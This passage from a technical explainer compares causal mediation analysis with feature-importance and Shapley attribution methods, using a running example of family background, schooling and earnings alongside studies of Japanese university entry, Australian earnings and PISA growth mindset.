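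Machine learning also requires cross-fitting. The analyst divides the people into groups, trains the models on all groups but one, calculates the correction for the group left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. Without this step, an overfitted model's errors on its training data are too small, which makes the correction too small. In the simulations of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Panel Data with Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2026), an estimator with cross-fitting was nearly unbiased. A simpler estimator without cross-fitting performed poorly for the mediated effect, but it also lacked two other refinements.

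That method removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant over time, which is useful when the exposure is something like a change in working hours. It can't estimate the effect of childhood background, because background also stays constant. Even a robust estimator does not correct for a confounder that nobody measured.

### Sensitivity analysis

Richiardi and colleagues describe a simple sensitivity analysis for risk ratios. It assumes that an unmeasured confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by γ. Among people with the same value of the mediator, a share p₁ of the disadvantaged and a share p₀ of the advantaged have the confounder.

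bias factor = [1 + (γ − 1) × p₁] ÷ [1 + (γ − 1) × p₀]

In a hypothetical study, people of low socioeconomic status have 2.3 times the risk of lung cancer, or 1.2 times after adjustment for smoking. Suppose a family history of lung cancer multiplies the risk by 2.5, and among non-smokers 20 percent of the disadvantaged and 5 percent of the advantaged have such a history. The bias factor is then 1.3 ÷ 1.075 = 1.21, so the whole direct effect of 1.2 could be an artefact.

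The analyst should also check the direction of the bias. If low socioeconomic status and the unmeasured factor both make smoking more likely, collider bias will usually make the direct effect look too small.

### School performance and university entry in Japan

Sociologists have long divided class gaps in education into primary effects, which work through school performance, and secondary effects, which are the remainder. The terms follow Raymond Boudon's 1974 work. *Another Look at Primary and Secondary Effects* (Fujihara 2026) applies disparity decomposition to this division, using a survey of 1,854 Japanese students and their mothers. Fujihara followed the students from 2015, their last year of junior high school, until 2023 to see who entered university.

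Seventy-two percent of students from the professional and managerial class entered university, compared with 43 percent of those from the working class. After adjustment for gender, the gap is 28.5 percentage points. The performance score is based on students' own reports of where they stood in their year, in five subjects and overall. The two classes' scores differed by about 0.4 standard deviations.

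The conventional method estimates each class's distribution of performance and its chance of university entry at each level of performance, then swaps the distributions between classes. If working-class students had the higher class's distribution of performance, 52 percent of them would enter university instead of 43 percent, which closes about 30 percent of the gap. But students with good grades may also have richer parents or more ambition, and the conventional method treats the contribution of these factors to university entry as an effect of grades. Adding such confounders to the conventional models shrinks the gap itself, so the percentage no longer refers to the original inequality. In Fujihara's decomposition, the gap stays at 0.285, and the confounders change only how much of it is attributed to performance.

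| Variables adjusted for | Share of the gap through performance |
|---|---|
| Gender (conventional method: 30%) | 29–32% |
| Also parents' education, neighbourhood, income, savings and similar | 24% |
| Also cram school, tutoring, study time and type of school | 23% |
| Also the child's and mother's hopes for university | 12–14% |

The results are ranges because they depend on which class's performance distribution is assigned to both classes, as in the two-by-two example. Fujihara concludes that performance accounts for 12 to 24 percent of the gap rather than 30, and that the conventional method overstates what raising performance could achieve.

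The drop from 30 to 24 percent is better supported than the drop to 12. Hopes for university may partly result from good grades, in which case adjusting for those hopes removes some of the effect of performance. They may also reflect a decision the family has already made, which belongs to the remainder. Fujihara treats 12 percent as a lower bound under the second interpretation. Treating cram school and study time as confounders, rather than as part of how families raise performance, changes the share by only one percentage point.

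The performance measure could make all these figures too low. Students rated themselves against others in their own year on a five-point scale from "top" to "bottom". An able student at a selective school may therefore have answered "average", and better-off families are probably more likely to use such schools. Fujihara recognises that measurement error attributes some of the effect of performance to the remainder. The remainder also includes every other route that the performance score doesn't capture, not only families' choices.

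Fujihara calculated that an unmeasured confounder would have to explain about 2.8 percent of the remaining variance in both performance and university entry to reduce the performance share to zero. Cram school attendance, the strongest benchmark he reports, explains about 2 percent of each. The margin is narrower than it appears because hopes for university were not among the benchmarks, and adding them to the model cut the estimated effect of performance by about half.

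Fujihara also replaced the logistic model of university entry with nine other kinds of model, including random forests, boosted trees and a neural network. For the gap between the highest and lowest class, adjusting for confounders lowered the performance share with every model except boosted trees, usually by 4 to 7 percentage points. The adjusted share was 41 percent with a single decision tree and between 23 and 26 percent with most other models. For the smaller gap between the highest and middle class, it was zero with a random forest and 35 percent with logistic regression. Fujihara attributes the zero to the forest's inability to extrapolate the effect of performance, and leaves doubly robust estimation and cross-fitting to later work.

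### Family background, education and earnings in Australia

The discussion paper *Does Family Background Affect Earnings through Education?* (Mendolia and Siminski, 2016) attributed 24 to 39 percent of the effect of family background on earnings in Australia to education. The published version, *Is Education the Mechanism Through Which Family Background Affects Economic Outcomes?* (2017), lowered the estimate to 21–37 percent for hourly earnings and found only 13–19 percent for wealth.

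The sample consisted of 4,681 employees aged 25 to 54. Background included both parents' occupations, education and countries of birth, the number of siblings, the mother's age at the employee's birth, and whether the father had been out of work for long. Because background has many parts, and so no single coefficient to compare before and after adding education, the researchers added up the contributions of all the background variables to each person's predicted earnings and measured how much this sum varied between people.

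share mediated = 1 − (spread with education held fixed ÷ spread without education in the model)

The spread is a standard deviation. In the running example, it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which gives the correct reduction of 75 percent. Using variances would give 94 percent because squaring exaggerates the fall.

The range from 21 to 37 percent reflects two ways of treating ability. The upper estimate does not adjust for cognitive skills and personality, so it attributes to education any advantage that able people would have had anyway. The lower estimate adjusts for them, which removes any part of education's effect that comes from improving those skills. The true share could still lie outside this range because of other errors.

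When the researchers measured background only by parents' earnings, estimated from the parents' occupations, education appeared to mediate between 33 and 66 percent of the effect of background on earnings. This was because a person's own education stood in for aspects of family background that the model lacked. A study with a narrow measure of background can therefore overstate how much of the effect education mediates. The richer measure still lacks parents' actual income, so some of this bias probably remains. Error in measuring education biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but the researchers think this error is smaller because people report their qualifications fairly accurately. They conclude that most of the effect of family background on earnings does not run through education.

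In the models without ability, a person's own education accounted for 74 percent of the effect of the father's education and 60 percent of the effect of the mother's, compared with 37 percent of the effect of background as a whole. If the same holds elsewhere, adding a person's own education to a predictive model will lower the importance of parental education much more than that of other background measures.

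### Growth mindset and test scores

A growth mindset is the belief that people can develop their intelligence. Some researchers have argued that it protects students from the effects of poverty, and schools have adopted programmes to encourage it. In *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries*, Madia, Gruijters and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the socioeconomic gap in achievement a growth mindset could account for. They used the PISA 2022 results of 503,656 students and compared those above their country's median family status with those below it.

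The gap in maths was 0.587 standard deviations. The four-way decomposition attributed 0.017 of it, or 2.9 percent, to mediation by mindset alone. For reading and science, the figure was 3.2 percent. In maths, the interaction part of mediation reduced the gap by 0.006, so mindset's overall mediated share was only 1.9 percent. As in the two-by-two example, the two maths shares differ because a growth mindset benefits richer students more. The estimated gap would be 0.529 if no student had a growth mindset and 0.579 if 60 percent in both groups had one, whereas the theory of protection predicts a narrower gap when more students have one.

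Madia and colleagues adjusted only for gender, migration status and country, and students answered the mindset question in the same survey round as the test. Doing well at school may lead students to believe that ability can grow, and good teaching may improve both mindset and scores. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as upper bounds. However, they measured mindset with a single question and reduced its four answers to two categories, and random error in a mediator lowers the share of the gap it appears to explain. The true share could be somewhat above 3 percent, but mindset could account for a large part of the gap only if measurement error hid most of its influence.

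## Importance scores that account for correlated features

Mediation analysis requires a causal order, and researchers don't always agree on one. In Fujihara's study, a student's hopes for university could be a result of good grades or a cause of them. An analyst who can't settle the order can still use the fitted model and the correlations among its features to learn how much of the information in one feature is also in another, and which columns the model gets that information from. This doesn't establish which of two correlated features affects the other.

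### Shuffling among similar people

Conditional permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008, shuffles a feature only among people who are similar on the other features. In the running example, each person gets the background (S) of somebody with about the same school attainment (M). This avoids most of the implausible combinations that plain shuffling creates.

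Close matches are rare when a model has many features, so analysts often use a regression instead. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) examines this method. The analyst predicts S from the other features, which here gives 0.5M, and subtracts the prediction from each person's actual S. She then shuffles these remainders across people and adds them back to the predictions. The method assumes that the remainders have the same distribution at every level of schooling, which is true of normally distributed data.

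The remainders have a variance of 0.75, as in the LOCO calculation.

conditional permutation importance of S = 2 × 0.1² × 0.75 = 0.015

conditional permutation importance of M = 2 × 0.6² × 0.75 = 0.54

Plain permutation gave scores of 0.02 for background and 0.72 for schooling. Conditional permutation, a common remedy for correlated features, lowers background's score by a quarter because it replaces each person's background with that of somebody with similar schooling, which differs less from their own. Neither of background's scores includes its effect through schooling.

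The conditional scores are exactly twice the LOCO scores of 0.0075 and 0.27. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this holds generally for squared error if the models are accurate, and recommend dividing the conditional score by two. The two methods then estimate the same quantity but make different errors. LOCO compares two separately trained models, whose errors don't fully cancel. In a linear model with normally distributed features, doubling the training data halves LOCO's average error for an irrelevant feature but cuts the conditional score's error to a quarter. When the researchers added an artificial, irrelevant feature to a breast cancer dataset and varied its correlation with the real ones, the conditional score gave it no importance.

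That makes the score useful for removing redundant features, but a cause that acts only through the other features also counts as redundant.

### Correcting the penalty for correlation

Some statisticians object that conditional scores penalise features for being correlated. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* treats this fault as equal in seriousness to making predictions for implausible people. It proposes a score that sums small changes in the prediction along paths that stay close to the real data. In a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, which gives 0.01 for background and 0.36 for schooling. Verdinelli and Wasserman's correction, which divides LOCO by the variance that remains in the feature, gives the same two numbers.

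Both corrections remove the penalty, but they only get back to the model's coefficient, which leaves out the mediated effect.

Whether an importance score should penalize correlated features depends on its purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of house prices, where floor area and the number of rooms contain much of the same information. Someone who wants to know what each feature adds to the other should discount both, while someone who wants to know whether each is a useful predictor should not.

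### Relative feature importance

Plain permutation breaks a feature's relation with all the other features, while conditional permutation preserves all of these relations. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose which relations to preserve. The analyst shuffles a feature only among people who are similar on a chosen set of variables, which can include variables the model never received.

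This lets analysts study background through the scores of other features. For example, the university that deleted background from its admissions model was left with the model 0.65M, in which background has no score because it is no longer a feature. Schooling has a permutation importance of 0.845, which falls to 0.585 when the analyst shuffles schooling only among applicants with similar backgrounds. The drop of 0.26 shows that the model still uses information that schooling shares with background.

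The method can also test whether a third variable accounts for the link between a feature and socioeconomic background. The analyst calculates the feature's importance relative to the third variable, then adds background to the chosen set. If the score falls further, the third variable doesn't account for the whole link.

König and colleagues tried this on simulated data with four features. To make the example easier to follow, call them background, school attainment, occupation and family contacts. Background affects attainment and contacts, and attainment affects occupation. The outcome depends only on occupation and contacts. A linear regression trained on 90,000 cases gave background and attainment coefficients of about zero, so their own scores were zero. The equations imply these scores for the other two features:

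| Relations preserved during shuffling | Occupation | Family contacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| With background | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| With attainment | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| With attainment and background | 0.18 | 2.00 |

The scores for occupation and contacts both fall when the shuffling preserves each feature's relation with background, so background is associated with both features. When the shuffling already preserves the relation with attainment, also preserving the relation with background doesn't change occupation's score, because attainment accounts for the whole link between background and occupation. The score for contacts still falls from 3 to 2, so part of the link between background and contacts doesn't go through attainment. The estimates from the simulation followed the same pattern.

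If a feature's score changes, the feature and the added variable must be related in the data. If the score doesn't change, the two may be unrelated, or the model may use the feature too little for a relation to affect its errors. The paper's significance test treats the fitted model as fixed, so it doesn't account for the chance that another training sample would have produced a different model.

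### Direct and associative importance

*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that traces shared information in both directions. The method can divide the importance of socioeconomic background among the columns through which information about background enters the model. It can also divide the importance of schooling among the variables that could have supplied the information in schooling.

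The method starts by replacing features with the values of unrelated people.

direct importance of a feature = fall in error when the analyst restores that column alone

associative importance of a variable = fall in error when she reconstructs every column from that variable

A feature's direct importance depends on which other columns already have their true values. If they all do, direct importance equals permutation importance, which is 0.02 for background and 0.72 for schooling. To compute background's associative importance, each person gets her own background back, along with the schooling of a random person from a similar background. The squared error falls from 1.43 to 1.11, so background's associative importance is 0.32. Schooling's is 0.845. Each associative importance equals the permutation importance the feature would have in a model that used it alone.

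To see where the 0.32 comes from, the analyst can let background's information enter through one column at a time.

| Columns reconstructed from background | Fall in error |
|---|---|
| Background only | 0.14 |
| Schooling only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.32 |

The first two rows add up to more than 0.32. Combining columns from different people makes the predictions less variable, which lowers the error by 0.06 in each of those rows for reasons unrelated to background. Averaging over the two orders, as a Shapley value does, removes this reduction and assigns 0.08 to background and 0.24 to schooling. Three quarters of background's associative importance therefore enters through schooling, the same as the mediated share of its total effect. This match depends on the relations being linear, background coming first and nothing confounding it.

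The other decomposition starts with schooling's direct importance of 0.72. If the analyst reconstructs the schooling column from background alone, she recovers an importance of 0.18. The remaining 0.54 is schooling's importance relative to background.

König and colleagues tested DEDACT in two simulations. In the first, a model diagnosed prostate cancer from a biomarker and whether the patient cycled. PSA, a protein measured in blood tests, had wrongly influenced the diagnoses in the training data, but the model did not receive PSA levels. The decomposition showed that the model got information about PSA through cycling, and that PSA could account for all of cycling's importance. König and colleagues suggest removing cycling from the model.

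The second simulation was a hypothetical model of income. Age affected income only through capital gains, years of education and working hours, while sex and race also had direct effects. DEDACT correctly identified the columns through which age, sex and race each entered the model. However, both simulations used linear relations and normally distributed noise, which make it easy to reconstruct one column from another. The researchers leave open how well the method works on more complex data. Like plain permutation, it can also create records of implausible people when it combines columns it reconstructed separately.

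### Splitting the explained variance

Conditional Shapley values can divide the variance that a model explains among its features. They average each feature's contribution over the two orders of entry from the earlier calculation. Background adds 0.16 when entered first and 0.0075 when entered second, while schooling adds 0.4225 and 0.27, respectively.

share of S = (0.16 + 0.0075) ÷ 2 = 0.084

share of M = (0.4225 + 0.27) ÷ 2 = 0.346

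Background gets 19 percent of the 0.43 that background and schooling explain together, compared with under 3 percent of the total permutation importance. This split gives background some credit for information it shares with schooling. If background had no direct effect, it would still get 12.5 percent, even though the model would not use it.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider it a defect for an importance score to credit a feature only because it correlates with another. In their example, one feature determines the outcome and a second merely correlates with the first at 0.6. The second would still get 18 percent of the explained variance, which could lead a scientist to report a false discovery. This objection is persuasive when the aim is to find the smallest useful set of predictors. It is less persuasive for socioeconomic background, which may be a cause of the other features even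 if it adds no predictive information to them.

*Accumulated Local Effects* raises a different objection, which is that a feature's share depends on the other features' coefficients. Suppose two features each have a coefficient of 1 and correlate at −0.9. Their effects mostly cancel in the data, so the model's predictions have a variance of only 0.2 and each feature gets 0.1. Yet a one-unit change in either feature alone would change the prediction by one unit. When a cause acts through a mediator, its share should depend to some extent on the mediator's coefficient, since the total effect c + ab also depends on b. But the Shapley split applies the same rule to every correlation, whether or not it comes from mediation.

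The split also depends on which columns the analyst includes. If she adds an exact copy of schooling, background's share falls from 19 to 14 percent.

### The same scores with the arrow reversed

As in the earlier case with no direct effect, the data would look the same if schooling affected background instead, provided all the variables are normally distributed. The scores in this table would therefore stay the same, and only the total effects would differ.

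| | Background (S) | Schooling (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Associative importance | 0.32 | 0.845 |
| Shapley split of explained variance | 0.084 | 0.346 |
| Total effect if background affects schooling | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total effect if schooling affects background | 0.1 | 0.65 |

DEDACT would still show that three quarters of background's associative importance comes through schooling, but in the reversed version that part would be confounding, because schooling would affect both background and the outcome. The prostate cancer simulation has a similar case. DEDACT attributes cycling's importance to PSA, but the paper cites evidence that cycling raises PSA levels. PSA, the supposed source of the information, would then be an effect of cycling.

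The order of events establishes the direction of influence for childhood background, but it helps much less with features like ambition and grades, which can affect each other over many years.

Even when the causal order is known, a single score may not determine how a cause and its mediator should rank. Urbaniak and colleagues consider a chain in which X affects Y only through M, and require a good score to distinguish the two roles. They give the higher score to M, the cause closer to the outcome, but call this a convention and consider the opposite choice "equally principled".

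### Matching the score to the question

Ewald and colleagues distinguish three questions about association, using the example of a doctor with several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a marker is related to the disease, whether it improves a prediction that uses all the other markers, or whether a particular group of markers could replace it. For the first question, they note that training a model on the marker alone takes much less computation than the equivalent conditional Shapley calculation. LOCO and conditional permutation both suit the second, though the paper finds it unclear which is better in practice. The third calls for relative importance, or for comparing models trained on the chosen group with and without the marker.

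Researchers still disagree about which question plain permutation importance answers. The guide links it to the first question if strong independence assumptions hold. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that it belongs with the second, because an accurate model has already learned to ignore features that add nothing. The running example supports them, since background has zero permutation importance when c = 0 but still correlates with the outcome. On the bicycle-rental data, they found that the year had no permutation importance or LOCO, although it helped predict rentals by itself. The guide's counterexamples use fitted models with unnecessary terms, which real models often have, so a positive permutation score is worth checking against a conditional one.

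*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) relates permutation scores to the conditional average treatment effect, a feature's effect among people with the same values on other variables. If those variables include schooling, the conditional effect of background is its direct effect.

| Question | Suitable score | Background | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the model respond to this column? | Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0.72 |
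| How much does the feature explain by itself? | Variance explained by a model with that feature alone | 0.16 | 0.4225 |
| How much does it add to all the others? | LOCO, or half the conditional permutation importance | 0.0075 | 0.27 |
| How much of schooling's importance could background supply? | Relative importance or DEDACT | | 0.18 of 0.72 |
| How can the explained variance be shared out? | Conditional Shapley values | 0.084 | 0.346 |
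| What would happen if the feature changed? | None without causal assumptions | | |

Raskutti and colleagues warn against swapping scores within an analysis, or testing them against each other, unless they are known to measure the same thing. An analyst without an agreed diagram can instead report two scores together, such as one for what a feature explains by itself and one for what it adds to the others. When the two differ as much as they do for background, most of the feature's information is also in the other features, so dates or other evidence that could establish which came first would be useful.

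## Shapley values that use a causal order

Some versions of the Shapley value use causal assumptions, unlike the scores in the last table. The analyst supplies a causal order, such as background before schooling, and that order determines how the expected values of the other features change when one feature is revealed. An early cause can then receive credit for its effect through later features.

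### One prediction divided four ways

Suppose a woman's background is one standard deviation below average and her schooling is half a standard deviation below, so S = −1 and M = −0.5. The model 0.1S + 0.6M predicts −0.40 for her, compared with an average prediction of 0. Every version of the Shapley value divides this −0.40 between S and M. They differ in how they fill in a feature that is still hidden and in which orders of revealing the features they count.

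In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) fill in the hidden features from the distribution they would have if someone set the revealed features to this person's values. Such an intervention is written as "do".

v(A) = E[f(X) | do(the features in A take this person's values)]

Setting S to −1 lowers her expected schooling to −0.5, so the expected prediction is −0.10 − 0.30 = −0.40. Setting M to −0.5 leaves expected background at 0, because schooling can't change the family someone grew up in, and the expected prediction is −0.30. The causal Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders.

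credit to S = ½ × (−0.40) + ½ × (−0.40 + 0.30) = −0.25

credit to M = ½ × (−0.30) + ½ × 0 = −0.15

| Version | Prediction with only S revealed | Prediction with only M revealed | Credit to S | Credit to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Conditional | −0.40 | −0.325 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Causal | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Asymmetric causal | −0.40 | Not used | −0.40 | 0 |

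The conditional version treats low schooling as evidence of a poorer family, which lowers the prediction a little further when only M is known. The asymmetric causal version uses only the order in which S comes before M. It attributes nothing to schooling because −0.5 is exactly the attainment expected of someone with her background. For a man with the same background but schooling of +0.5, the prediction is 0.20, and this version attributes −0.40 to background and +0.60 to schooling.

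Heskes and colleagues also split each credit into a direct and an indirect part. When S is revealed, the direct part is the change in the prediction with the distribution of schooling left as it was, and the indirect part is the further change once schooling responds. If S comes first, the direct part is −0.10 and the indirect part is −0.30. If S comes second, the direct part is still −0.10, but the indirect part is 0 because schooling is already fixed. The averages are −0.10 and −0.15, whereas marginal values have no indirect part.

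### Half of the mediated effect

In the running example, causal Shapley values credit background with only part of its total effect on the prediction, although Heskes and colleagues present them as explaining a feature's total effect. Background gets 0.25 per standard deviation, which is its direct effect of 0.1 plus half of its mediated effect of 0.3. Schooling gets the other half of the mediated effect, because in half of the orders it is fixed before background is revealed.

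The credit therefore still depends on which mediators the survey recorded. The table adds job contacts (J) and help with a home deposit (D), as in the earlier calculation.

| Features in the model | Causal credit to S per standard deviation | Asymmetric causal credit |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| S, M | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| S, M, J | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| S, M, J, D | 0.20 | 0.40 |

This decline is much smaller than the fall in permutation importance from 0.32 to 0. But these mediators don't affect each other. If background affected income only through a chain from grades to degree to occupation, it would get credit only in the quarter of orders where it came before all three. A longer chain would reduce its share further. The asymmetric version is better for someone who wants the total effect of background and is sure that background came first.

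Neither causal nor asymmetric causal Shapley values necessarily move background to the top of a ranking. If the features are normally distributed, background's mean absolute value is 0.08 with marginal values, 0.20 with causal values and 0.32 with asymmetric causal values. The corresponding figures for schooling are 0.48, 0.43 and 0.41. Schooling ranks first in all three cases, but its figure falls from 6 times background's with marginal values to about 1.3 times with asymmetric causal values.

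### The same data under different diagrams

Marginal and conditional values depend only on the model and the data. Causal values also depend on the diagram, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with four diagrams that imply the same distribution of two features. Applied to the woman in the example, the four give these results:

| Assumed relation between S and M | Conditional credit (S, M) | Causal credit (S, M) |
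|---|---|---|
| Background affects schooling | −0.24, −0.16 | −0.25, −0.15 |
| Schooling affects background | −0.24, −0.16 | −0.09, −0.31 |
| A hidden variable affects both | −0.24, −0.16 | −0.10, −0.30 |
| Each affects the other | −0.24, −0.16 | −0.24, −0.16 |

In the third row, changing a person's background would not change their schooling, so the causal values equal the marginal ones. The conditional values still include an influence that background doesn't have.

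An analyst rarely knows the full causal diagram. With the method of Heskes and colleagues, the analyst only has to put groups of features in a partial order, one after another, and decide whether the features within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. For a survey of adults, the groups could be parents' circumstances, then schooling, then work.

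They tried this on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., putting the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. October 10 and December 3, 2012, were both about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Similarly, if two people have the same degree, one may have gone further in school than their family background would suggest and the other less far, but marginal values give their schooling the same credit.

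### Explaining the algorithm or the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal Shapley values are the right ones for explaining an algorithm. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, and changing one does not change the others, so a hidden feature should keep its overall distribution, however the real characteristics affect one another.

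The main example has two yes/no features, X₁ and X₂, that always have the same value, and a model that uses only X₁. When both features equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values give half of that difference to X₂, even though the model ignores it, while marginal Shapley values give X₂ nothing.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion records, and found much smaller errors for marginal values. However, they defined the correct answer for a linear model as the marginal Shapley value itself. The comparison therefore shows how far conditional values depart from marginal ones, but it can't show that marginal values are the right standard.

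Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal values ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, and that people don't usually explain events this way. They don't distinguish real characteristics from inputs. Their values give X₂ credit only if the diagram has an arrow from X₂ to X₁.

The two sides answer different questions about the woman in the example. If a clerk changed her background field from −1 to 0, the prediction would rise from −0.40 to −0.30. If she had instead grown up in an average family, her schooling would also have been 0.5 higher, and the prediction would have been 0. Janzing and colleagues are right about the effect of changing the field, and their values suit an audit of what a model does with its inputs. Someone asking what family background contributed to her prediction needs the second comparison.

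The dispute is easy to miss because software often labels marginal Shapley values "interventional", referring to interventions on the model's inputs. A report that uses "interventional SHAP" has probably not used a causal diagram of the features.

### Sex in the census data

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, introduced counting only the orders that put known causes before their effects. The method fills in hidden features from conditional distributions rather than interventional ones. In the running example this still gives −0.40 and 0, because background comes first and nothing confounds it with schooling.

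The analysts trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the eight other features in the causal order. Those eight included education, marital status and occupation. The analysts specified no order within either group.

Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equal to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. That is a lot, because the model was 85 percent accurate and always guessing the lower income would be 76 percent accurate. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model uses more directly.

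Part of this may be duplication. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" that reveal a person's sex, so a model can get the same information from either column. The asymmetric value assigns the shared credit to sex, the earlier column, whether relationship is a mediator or just a second record of sex.

Frye and colleagues also show that the asymmetric values of the features placed first add up to the accuracy the model gains from those features alone. With enough data, this equals the accuracy of a separate model trained only on those features. They confirmed this on recordings of brain activity by training a new model for each successive time step. The asymmetric value of socioeconomic background therefore gives much the same information as a model without the mediators. Such a model is easier to fit and explain, but asymmetric values can be calculated for a model already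 in use, and they divide every person's prediction among all the features.

With the order reversed so that schooling comes first, the woman's background gets only −0.075, which measures what it adds to the prediction once schooling is known. Frye and colleagues use this kind of order to look for discrimination. In their simulated university admissions, men got in more often only because more women applied to the competitive department. When department came first in the order, sex received no credit. In another simulation, men at the university also recommended other men, and sex received credit even though the data didn't record the referrals. The test would be less reliable if an unmeasured trait affected both department and admission, because collider bias could then create or hide a difference between men and women.

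### The cost of fixing the order

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds a causal arrow that represents no actual effect. Suppose a model predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent features is "yes", and 0 otherwise, and each feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If the prediction is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature 1/4. Now the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, although the first has no influence on the second. The first feature's credit falls to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2, because knowing only the first feature doesn't change the expected prediction.

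The jump comes from the interaction between the features. A linear model has no interactions, so the order wouldn't change the features' credits if background had no effect on schooling. Milder interactions produce smaller jumps. In the earlier example, the chance of a degree was 0.1 or 0.5 for poorer children, depending on their grades, and 0.2 or 0.7 for richer ones. Suppose half of the children are richer, and half of each group have good grades, so background doesn't affect grades. For a richer child with good grades, background gets a credit of 0.0875 without an order and 0.075 if it has to come first.

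Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric values may be preferable when the order in time is clear, and symmetric ones when the causal diagram may be wrong. The order is clear for a parent's job in childhood and a child's later degree, but much less clear for ambition and grades. An analyst who fixes the order of all the features therefore risks getting some of it wrong. Fixing only the position of background avoids that risk.

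### Giving credit to arrows

Other methods divide the prediction among the arrows of the diagram and then add up the credit on the arrows that leave each feature. Shapley Flow (2021) gives credit to paths through the diagram. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that it treats features in the middle of a path as only passing on what they receive. In the running example, schooling would get no credit for the part of attainment unrelated to background.

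The paper's own method, DAG-SHAP, switches on the arrows in the causal graph one at a time. When the arrow from S to M is on, schooling responds to the woman's actual background, while the model's direct input for S still varies as it does in the population. The method must switch on every arrow into a feature before any arrow out of it.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Background to schooling | −0.30 |
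| Background to prediction | −0.10 |
| Schooling to prediction | 0 |

Background's total is −0.40, the same as with asymmetric values, but the table also shows the route by which background affects the prediction. The two methods always give the same totals in a linear model.

Asymmetric values and DAG-SHAP can disagree when features interact. Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric values never credit an early cause for interacting with a later feature, because the early cause always comes first. DAG-SHAP lets the direct arrow from background come after the arrow from schooling. In the degree example, assume the original 30 and 70 percent shares of good grades and equally large groups. For a richer child without good grades, background then gets 0.165 with asymmetric values and 0.153 with DAG-SHAP. The DAG-SHAP figure is lower because the direct effect of a richer family on the chance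 of a degree is smaller for a child with poor grades.

The paper's example with Y = max(X₁, X₂) doesn't distinguish DAG-SHAP from asymmetric causal values. DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 to the first feature and 0.5 to the second, and asymmetric causal values would give the same. Symmetric causal values give 0.75 and 1.25.

In experiments on simulated, census and wage data, DAG-SHAP came closest to a benchmark. On wage data with IQ, education and years with an employer, its average error for a neural network was 0.08, compared with 0.27 for marginal values and 1.76 for asymmetric ones. But the benchmark splits each cause into a separate copy for each arrow and then credits the copies, so DAG-SHAP, which credits arrows, was likely to do well on it. The results show that how credit is divided matters for models with strong interactions, but they don't establish which division is correct.

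### Genes that act through the stage of a disease

Medical researchers face a problem similar to the one with socioeconomic background when they add genetic data to a model that already includes disease stage. The genes often improve the predictions very little. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) warn in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that researchers may wrongly conclude that genes are irrelevant, even though part of their effect acts through disease stage.

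They first show that, in a linear case with one gene variable and one measure of disease, the asymmetric value credits the gene with its total effect, as it did for background in the running example.

They then used a random forest to predict relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the chance that the model puts two patients in the right order of risk, so guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754, and refitting it without any of the gene variables lowered this to 0.731.

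| Score | Genes | Disease stage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy after refitting without the genes | 0.023 | |
| Symmetric Shapley share | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Asymmetric Shapley share, genes before stage | 0.173 | 0.062 |

Most of the increase from 0.023 to 0.173 comes from sharing the overlapping information, which needs no causal order. Putting genes before stage adds the remaining 0.043. Reporting only the first and last figures would overstate how much the causal order contributes.

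The causal order is also less certain than for family background. The gene variables measure gene activity, which could change as a cancer advances. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against a causal reading without further assumptions. They prefer asymmetric values to causal ones partly because they don't know how age, sex and the tumour's location are causally related to the genes.

### Learning the diagram from the data

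*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without an expert's diagram. The method starts by connecting every pair of variables and removes a connection when the two are independent given some of the others. It then uses the pattern that remains to assign a direction to as many connections as it can, estimates the strength of each effect, and gives more credit to features with larger estimated effects on the outcome.

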